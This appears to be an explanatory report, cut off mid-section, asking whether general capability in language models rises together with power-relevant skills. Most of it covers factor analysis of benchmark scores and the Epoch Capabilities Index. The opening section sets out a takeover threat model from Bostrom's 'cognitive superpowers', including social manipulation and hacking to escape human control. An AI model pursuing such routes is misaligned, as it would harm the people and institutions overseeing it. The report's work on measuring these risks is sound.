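# General capability in AI systems and whether it lifts every skill that brings power

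## What a general capability factor is and which skills matter for power

A general capability factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared differences between AI models' test scores. Language models that do well on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, mostly do well on others. A single number per model, its position on this dimension, can therefore summarize much of a long table of results. The term does not specify what causes the differences between models.

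The statistic bears on whether an AI system that becomes much better in general also becomes better at everything that brings power. A model that writes better code and solves harder mathematics may also be better at persuading people and breaking into networks. If such skills reliably improve together, a rising benchmark average is a warning about every skill that brings power. If they don't, someone has to test each skill separately, and one could get far ahead of the average before anyone noticed.

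### Bostrom's list and four skills to follow

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes how each would be useful.

| Superpower | What an AI system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
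| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the rest |

Bostrom calls a skill "super" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. No benchmark comes close to measuring that. For most purposes, it is enough to use the weaker notion of a power-relevant skill, which is one that could give an AI system influence over people, institutions or physical resources.

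This report examines four such skills: persuasion, hacking, planning and physical tasks. Persuasion and planning are plainer names for what Bostrom calls social manipulation and strategising. Researchers can test each of these, and hacking, separately from the other skills. Bostrom's list covers only cognitive abilities, but physical skill also matters because a system that can't get anything moved has little use for a military force or a stolen power grid. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant found an AI that runs a fleet of self-driving trucks, trains, ships and planes more worrying than one that only trades shares, because the transport AI could act on the physical world.

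The other items on the list are weaker tests. Intelligence amplification and technology research rely on programming, mathematics and science, which benchmarks already cover, so a factor built from those benchmarks should track them. Economic productivity combines nearly every skill.

Bostrom allowed for AI agents with very different skill profiles and did not assume that the six would arrive together. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, notes that he also imagined "domain-specific" superintelligences, far beyond humans in one field and useless outside it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post on X in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

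Part of the trouble is that writers use "intelligence" in different senses. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses it for a "loose cluster of abilities" that lets humans transform the world, and adds that very little depends on the term. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for moving between several meanings, including the ability to do most of what human minds can do and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. Intelligence can grow unevenly if it is a cluster of abilities, but not if it is a single quantity.

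The skills may share an ingredient. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that hacking and social manipulation both depend partly on prediction, of computer networks and of people respectively. A system that got better at prediction in general would improve at both. But his analysis also gives reason to doubt that the skills would rise together. He divided good prediction into accurate computation, speed, prior assumptions and data. He argued that a system trying to improve itself reaches limits on accuracy and speed, and has no intelligent way to revise its own prior assumptions. That leaves data, which it has to collect from whatever it wants to predict, and records of network traffic would presumably help it little in predicting voters.

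Skills can also substitute for one another. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, explains that in Bostrom's terms, different kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with extreme social skill could recruit human AI researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking could steal the money to pay for such work. This is a serious point about danger, but it concerns what a system might do over time with the skills it has, which a correlation between test scores can neither confirm nor refute.

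The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence brings power at all. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replied, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. One reader in the group made the related objection that humans may owe their position to better ways of storing and passing on information, which is a fairly specific improvement, rather than to general intelligence. Both objections are reasons to look at particular skills.

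### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where x is the distance of one model's score from the average on one test, y is the same model's distance from the average on another test, and Σ means a sum over all the models. At 1 the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them.

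The search for a single factor behind many test scores began with *General Intelligence*, a 1904 paper in which the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. The highest was between Classics and French, and the lowest, oddly, was between musical talent and telling tones apart, although musical talent correlated with Classics at 0.63.

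Psychologists say a set of tests shows a positive manifold when every test correlates positively with every other. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies this definition to language models, replacing pupils with models and school subjects with benchmarks. He also requires each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models with scores on both.

Spearman argued that dissimilar activities correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on one common function. He estimated how strongly each activity correlated with this "general intelligence" and squared the result to get the share due to the common function. The correlation for Classics was 0.99, which leaves almost nothing specific to Classics. For music it was 0.70, so about 49% was common and 51% was specific to music. For judging weights it was 0.44, giving a common share of 19%.

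Some of Spearman's figures depend heavily on a correction for measurement error. At a village school, the raw correlations between three gradings of intelligence and three tests of the senses averaged only 0.38. The gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) to reach a "true" correlation of about 1. The correction is valid if the disagreement within each group is entirely error. If the three senses are different abilities, it treats part of that difference as error and overstates the correlation.

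### Components, factors and residuals

Two methods reduce a table of correlations to a few dimensions, and writers often treat them as one.

Principal component analysis begins by putting every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model:

C₁ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ, where w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ² = 1

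Here z₁ to zₖ are a model's rescaled scores on k tests, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. The condition on the squares prevents the variance from growing just because the weights do. The largest variance the sum can have is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. Since k rescaled tests have a total variance of k, the first component's share is λ₁/k. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. On Spearman's six school measures, the first component would account for about 68% of the total variance.

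Factor analysis begins with a guess about how the scores came about:

zⱼ = ℓⱼg + eⱼ

One hypothesis is that a model's score on test j equals ℓⱼg + eⱼ, where g is a hidden quantity common to all tests, ℓⱼ is a number specific to test j, and eⱼ is a remainder unrelated to the other tests. If so, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their ℓ values. If real data don't fit this rule, the hypothesis is wrong or needs another factor.

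A principal component is a weighted sum that anyone can compute from any table of scores, even one filled with random numbers. A factor is a hypothesized, unobserved variable that accounts only for what the tests share, whereas a component also includes some of what is specific to each test. When the tests are highly correlated, the two rank models in nearly the same order, so researchers often use the first principal component as a stand-in for the general factor.

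The loading ℓⱼ is the correlation between a test and the factor, and its square is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. For a component, the loading is wⱼ√λ₁. Krakauer instead calls the weight itself the "loading", so a value of 0.45 in a set of five tests with a first eigenvalue of 4.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

A residual is the part of a score that the general factor doesn't predict, or zⱼ − ℓⱼg. A model with a large positive residual in coding is better at coding than its general level predicts. Residuals can also reveal smaller groupings. When Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French pair had in common, so 74% was shared and 26% was specific to each language.

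How many components deserve attention? Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, by luck. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, deals with this by computing the eigenvalues of random tables of the same size and keeping component i only if

λᵢ (real data) > λᵢ (random data)

Krakauer makes his random tables by shuffling the real scores. The research group Epoch AI instead generates new random data of the same shape in its analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

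### Four tests, and then a fifth

Suppose that a set of models has taken four tests, in mathematics, coding, science and reading, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, and four equal weights whose squares add up to 1 are 0.5 each. The variance of the weighted sum has four terms for the tests themselves and twelve for their pairings, each multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5:

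λ₁ = 0.25 × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.8) = 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4

The first component accounts for 3.4 of the total variance of 4, or 85%. The other three account for 0.2 each. Every test has a loading of 0.5 × √3.4, or about 0.92, on the first component.

Factor analysis gives a slightly lower figure for the same table. Any two loadings must multiply to 0.8, so each is √0.8, about 0.89, and the factor explains 80% of each test. The component explains five points more because it is a sum of the four test scores, so it includes variation specific to each test.

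The factor and the component differ more in the residuals they leave. Removing the factor leaves uncorrelated residuals, whereas removing the component leaves every pair negatively correlated. This follows from arithmetic alone, and the correlation is −1/3 with four equally correlated tests and −1/4 with five. Negative correlations between residuals are therefore not enough to show that models trade one skill for another.

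Now give the same models a fifth test, in persuasion. How will it correlate with the other four? The existing table hardly restricts the answer: if the correlation is the same with all four, anything between −0.92 and 0.92 is mathematically possible. Four cases:

| Correlation of persuasion with each of the four tests | First eigenvalue | Share of variance across five tests | Loading of persuasion |
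|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.20 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 3.54 | 71% | 0.43 |
| 0 | 3.40 | 68% | 0 |
| −0.3 | 3.54 | 71% | −0.43 |

In all four cases, the original tests still correlate at 0.8 and their first component still accounts for 85% of the variance. That figure applies only to the mathematics, coding, science and reading tests in this set of models. Even when persuasion is included as a fifth test, the first component's share is a poor guide to persuasion, because it is 71% whether persuasion correlates with the other scores at 0.3 or at −0.3.

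### Three claims that people run together

"AI systems have general intelligence" can mean that their test scores correlate, that one cause explains the correlation, or that this cause also raises skills nobody has tested. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Anyone with a table of scores can check whether they correlate.

The claim that a single cause produces these correlations is harder to establish. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the first principal component of test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. In 1904 Spearman wrote of a common function "or group of functions" and left its nature to later work. He came to regard it as more than a statistic, and Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he thought it tapped into "mental energy". Other psychologists accepted the correlations but rejected the single cause. Godfrey Thomson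 proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes. In a more recent theory, separate abilities help one another develop.

An outside quantity can also create a correlation or hide one. In one small group, Spearman found that sharper senses seemed to go with lower intelligence, with a correlation of −0.39 after his correction for error. Both measures were also related to age, and when he removed its influence, the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small to establish much more than that such distortion can happen. For language models, release date can also distort correlations. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. This inflates the correlations, whatever caused the progress.

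Even if a single cause were proven to underlie the general factor, it might not affect an untested skill. For example, if the cause were the amount of text a model had learned from, more text could raise scores on every written exam without improving a robot's grip. Finding out requires testing the skill in enough models to see how strongly it loads on the general factor.

Researchers interpret the general capability factor in three main ways. On the single-ability view, one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, including untested ones. On the separate-skills view, skills are largely distinct and improve together because developers work on all of them. On the measurement view, which is the most cautious, the factor summarises how the chosen models score on the chosen tests and gives little information about causes or about skills outside the tests.

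## What factor analyses of language models have found

Six research groups have published analyses of how language models' benchmark scores correlate, with samples ranging from 29 models to more than 4,000. All report mostly positive correlations, but they disagree about how many dimensions explain them. Some groups find a single dimension, one finds three, and others find a general dimension plus smaller, more specific ones.

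### Three factors in 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest analysis and one of the smallest. It covers 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT. It uses their scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests that range from summarizing news to school mathematics. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56.

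They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which together account for 82% of the variance. They then rotated the solution, re-expressing the factors so that each task loads mainly on one of them, and allowed the factors to correlate.

| Factor | Typical tasks | Correlation with model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
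|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarizing news articles, answering questions about a passage or a book | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next piece of text in collections of English writing and tweets | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | School mathematics, pattern puzzles, a test for social bias | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Larger models did better on all three factors, with size measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions, reasoned better but were worse at plain text prediction. This makes sense because the tuning trains a model to give useful replies rather than continue text. Instruction tuning's correlation of 0.23 with comprehension is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

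The three-factor solution came from only 29 models and fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a statistical model reproduces the correlations than one that assumes there are none, was 0.70, and the usual mark for a good fit is 0.95. Burnell and colleagues found the same three factors using a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, but they used the same 29 models. Two of these, both large InstructGPT models, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor. The next best scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored between 0 and −0.60. Much of the "reasoning" factor in this data set therefore reflects the gap between two closely related models and the rest.

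### A strong general factor in 591 models

Sample size was less of a problem for Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models were near-copies, so the researchers removed duplicates in several steps, first comparing scores and then names, which left 591. Two larger versions of the sample, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

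One study of language models used 12 tests built to match four abilities from research on human intelligence: reasoning about new problems, specialized knowledge, reading, and mathematical knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, higher than the usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The researchers' planned model, with four abilities under a general factor, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a single factor didn't fit well either. The model that did fit had a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. Its CFI was 0.984. They arrived at this model after looking at the data, so its good fit is weaker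 evidence than a good fit for the planned model would have been.

The general factor explains 65.6% of the variance (the average of the 12 squared loadings), which many accounts round to 66%. Other accounts cite 85%, which comes from a 2023 paper that Ilić published alone, using a simpler factor analysis of two public leaderboards. The two figures are based on different models, tests and methods.

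Ilić and Gignac discuss why the general factor explains more of the variance in models' scores than the 40% to 50% typical of people. Some of their tests have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so there is little measurement error to weaken the correlations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. They also concede that their tests cover a narrower range of abilities than a good human test battery and don't include spatial ability.

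The 12 tests are less varied than they might appear. Nine come from one benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and three of those nine draw on the same elementary mathematics section. The three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are practically one test.

Model size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and only 0.11 with the knowledge and reading factor. Size therefore explains about 29% of the variance in general factor scores in this sample (0.54 squared). Those scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly beyond 30 billion.

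### Danish tests, newer models and rank correlations

A set of Danish tests that went beyond exam questions also produced one large dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models on eight tasks, including the official citizenship test, news summaries, replies to questions on Twitter and judging the mood of tweets. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance across the eight tasks. The citizenship test was the best single predictor of performance on the others.

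The same paper also reports much higher figures from factor analysis, 95% in the abstract and 93% in a table, where the second factor accounts for the other 7%. Because the two figures in the table add up to 100%, they are presumably shares of the variance that the factors explain rather than of all the variance in the scores. The 75% is the figure to compare with other studies. The number of models is also uncertain, because the paper gives 54 in its description of the experiment and 83 in its analysis.

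To check their ranking, Holm and colleagues asked Danish speakers to compare answers from 18 of the models without knowing which model wrote which. The resulting ranking correlated with the benchmark at about 0.8, so a general score built from small tests can evidently track something users notice.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Based on parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant, and then built tests of other abilities.

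Epoch AI skipped factors and looked at the correlations directly. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps. This suits benchmarks whose scores bunch up near 100% as models improve. Over 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The page has some slips: its description of the analysis counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures.)

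Correlations fall only from 0.79 between benchmarks in the same domain to 0.68 between benchmarks in different domains. The drop would probably be much larger if mathematics, coding and reasoning were mostly separate skills with separate histories. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of models matters a great deal. One benchmark has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, a range wide enough for release date to inflate its correlations. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models has more room to differ from the rankings on other benchmarks.

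### Six possible structures and 4,287 models

These studies mostly worked with one score per test. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), went down to single questions. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, and recorded which questions each of 4,287 models answered correctly on six benchmarks:

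- MMLU-Pro, general knowledge
- IFEval, following precise instructions
- BBH, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks
- MATH Level 5, high-school mathematics
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MuSR, "soft" reasoning that combines many pieces of information

They tested six hypotheses about how abilities are organized by checking how well each reproduced the pattern of right and wrong answers. There were more than 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so they drew a small random sample from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times.

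The structure they preferred is the bifactor model. It extends the factor equation from the previous section by one term:

zⱼ = ℓⱼg + mⱼsₖ + eⱼ

Here j stands for a single question instead of a whole test. The new term contains sₖ, a factor specific to the question's benchmark k, and mⱼ, which measures how much the question depends on sₖ. The specific factors are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so sₖ covers only what the questions in one benchmark share beyond general capability.

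| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | CFI (higher is better) | Held-out AUC (higher is better) | Held-out error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| General factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Separate abilities that may correlate | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
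| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

RMSEA and CFI measure how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The held-out figures measure how well it predicts answers that were not used to fit it. AUC is the chance that the structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. All values are medians over the repetitions.

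The last structure in the table fits the correlations best but predicts held-out answers barely better than guessing, which is typical of a model that is too flexible. The bifactor model does well on both measures.

Held-out accuracy barely distinguishes a structure with a general factor, which reaches 0.91, from one with six unrelated abilities, which reaches 0.90. The two tied at 0.95 when Hardy and colleagues combined the repetitions in another way. The difference is small because a model's results on other mathematics questions, for example, are enough to guess whether it will get a new one right. The case for a general factor rests on the correlations between benchmarks, which unrelated abilities can't reproduce. A single general factor raises the comparative fit index (CFI) for these correlations from 0.31 to 0.70, and the six specific factors add only another 0.10.

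None of the six structures reaches the usual 0.95 threshold, and all of them underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate. The benchmark labels are part of the problem, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions between benchmarks at random. They also mention that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

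The data measure some specific factors much more reliably than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general factor has a reliability of 0.85, the specific factors for instruction following and mathematics have 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four specific factors are below 0.30. IFEval and MATH therefore measure something definite beyond general capability, while the general-knowledge, science and reasoning benchmarks measure little beyond it.

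### Size, contributors and trade-offs

Hardy and colleagues also estimated the sources of variance in leaderboard scores. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for the largest share, 43%. Contributors, the people and organizations that submitted the models, account for about 9%, compared with 4% for the type of network and 2% for the kind of tuning. Contributor is a proxy for many things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data and recipes. In a separate estimate, they attribute about 40% of the variance to model size, but this overlaps with the other figures and can't be added to them.

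Model size affects performance mainly through the general factor. With contributor and tuning held constant, a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a rise of 1.05 on that factor's scale, and this estimate is very stable. Only one specific factor, for general knowledge, also rises clearly with size, by 0.52. The changes in the other five are between −0.08 and 0.13. Bigger models do better on graduate science questions, for example, almost entirely because they are better in general.

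The paper claims that gains from scaling on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another, but its estimates for model size give this little support. The text describes a small negative effect of size on the MuSR factor, while the results table lists the effect as +0.04, with a reliability of only 0.07.

The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for instruction tuning. Models with an instruction-tuned chat format score 1.82 higher on the factor specific to instruction following and 1.03 lower on the one specific to soft reasoning. The gain is almost the same from one sample of questions to the next, but the loss varies much more. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the techniques that make models obedient may slightly damage looser kinds of reasoning. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which models got worse at text prediction.

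A lower score on a specific factor doesn't necessarily mean a lower raw score, because the general factor can rise at the same time and more than offset the loss. The data are also observational. Contributors chose which models to tune and how to label them, so tuned and untuned models may differ in other ways.

### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
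| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, nine of them from MMLU | Factor analysis with a nested group factor | General factor 66%, plus a knowledge and reading factor |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 (or 54) | 8 Danish tasks | Principal components, then factor analysis | One dimension, 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor, 75% |
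| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair of benchmarks | 17 (or 15) benchmarks | Rank correlations | Median 0.73 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 benchmarks, by question | Comparison of six structures | General factor plus one specific factor per benchmark |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, as a rough calculation shows. For k tests with an average correlation of r, the sum from the four-test example becomes 1 + (k − 1)r, and the first principal component has at least that much variance. For the 27 HELM tasks this is 1 + 26 × 0.56, or 15.6 out of 27, so a single component covers at least 58% of the variance even in the data that yielded three factors. For the 12 tests of Ilić and Gignac, the same sum gives at least 75%. Their 66% is lower because the nested factor and the links between similar tests account for some of the variance that would be included in a single component.

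Finding three factors is thus compatible with finding one general factor. The three HELM factors correlate with one another at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, so an analyst could fit a general factor above them, though it would be fairly weak.

The choice of tests matters more. HELM includes several tasks that measure bare text prediction, and none of the other studies has a comparable group. Instruction tuning lowers scores on those tasks and raises scores on reasoning, so in a sample that mixes tuned and untuned models, the text prediction tasks are bound to form their own factor. Without them, one of the three factors disappears. Conversely, when nine of twelve tests come from the same exam, skills that the exam doesn't cover cannot appear as separate factors.

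The number of factors can also depend on the rule used to count them. Holm and colleagues ran the same analysis on other leaderboards and applied two common rules, parallel analysis and the Kaiser criterion, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is above 1. On an Open LLM Leaderboard table of 2,859 models and six tests, one rule gives a single factor and the other gives two, although the first factor is more than 30 times as large as the second. On HELM Lite, a shorter relative of HELM, both rules give two.

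The names of the factors are even less trustworthy than the number of factors. Researchers name a factor by looking at which tests load on it. Hardy and colleagues point out that in work by Polo and colleagues, a "general knowledge" skill mattered eight times as much for a test of what pronouns refer to as for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

### Checking a new test against the general component

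None of these studies included a test of persuasion or physical skill. A simple method can show whether scores on such a test would correlate with scores on the others. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues applied this method to AI safety benchmarks because they suspected that many of them actually measure general capability.

One study computed the first principal component of a set of ordinary capability benchmarks and used each model's position on it as its capability score. It then correlated that score with the same models' results on a safety benchmark that was not used to compute the component. A correlation near 1 means that a developer can improve on the safety benchmark just by building a more capable model. Leaving the safety benchmark out of the component is essential. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its own capability index and individual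 benchmarks, but it calculates the index from those benchmarks, so some of the agreement is automatic.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score higher on tests of hazardous knowledge. These tests use multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A low score counts as safe, so on this measure more capable models were less safe. However, the tests measure exam knowledge, and someone can know how an attack works without being able to carry it out. The questions also have the same form as many of those in the capability benchmarks.

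Haznitrama and colleagues made a similar comparison with new tests they adapted from clinical psychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. One of the tests, Raven's matrices, has the solver complete a grid of figures. It correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average when the models saw the puzzles as images. This could be a skill that doesn't improve with general capability, but even with all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.57 to 0.68.

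## The view that one ability raises performance on nearly everything

If one ability drives performance on most tasks, a model's results on a few tests should predict its results on the rest. Such prediction is the best argument for the single-ability view because a forecast of a hidden score can be wrong, whereas a factor analysis only describes existing scores.

### One scale for many benchmarks

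The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for general capability. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, so averages can't be compared directly. The method behind the index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It assumes that scores follow a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

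expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12% and one at 160 would score 88%. Models at 180 and 190 would both score above 99%, too close to show which is more capable. With a slope of 0.1, the models at 140 and 160 would score 27% and 73%.

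A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

The curve depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Stretching the scale would also change no prediction if the slopes shrank to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These values are chosen for convenience, and only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful.

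In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem before answering. The rate for other models is 6 points a year.

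Small gaps between scores may not reflect real differences in capability. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval overlaps with the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version of the method, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

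The index supports the single-ability view less than one might think, because a single ability is built into its formula. The formula gives every model one C, and it would still produce a ranking if mathematics and coding were unrelated, though that ranking would predict scores badly. The straight-line rise in estimated capabilities over time is stronger evidence, because the method doesn't use release dates or computing power. But steady progress on many separate skills could produce the same line.

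The indices for single fields are a better check. Epoch AI calculates them on the same scale, so Astra's 170 in mathematics means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the frontier. That is fairly small, and it favours the single-ability view, at least for two skills that every leading developer works on. However, Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

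### From training compute to harder tasks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models' scores on simple tests to predict their performance on complicated ones. They collected scores for 77 base models (models before any post-training) from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

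The first principal component, a weighted average of all the measures, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mainly emphasized programming.

Ruan and colleagues then connected these components to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text. Their hypothesis has two steps:

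S = θ log T + ν

accuracy on a new task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

T is training compute and S represents the model's three components. θ and ν are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. β and α are specific to each task and are the same for all families. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation. This held even for families trained mostly on code or on many languages.

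The second equation makes the forecasts. To test it, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the performance of the other 30. Earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability on some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts matched the rise in performance well, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released or collected after that date, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

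They made similar forecasts on two collections of tasks for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. The formula predicted GPT-4's results from those of much weaker models. This is impressive, but it was tested on very few models. The held-out set was the top 10% of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The forecasts also used all three components, and the programming test had a large weight in both. So the evidence supports a few shared abilities, one of them close to programming, rather than a single one.

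If one ability raised scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, it was probably not text prediction, the ability that compute improves in the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing frontier models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the two models differ little on this measure in OpenAI's recent figures, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A change in how the models split text into pieces may distort the comparison, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text.

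### BenchPress and the missing scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) made the broadest attempt at prediction, covering 133 benchmarks. They used a method called BenchPress to study whether a developer could run a few tests and infer the results of the rest.

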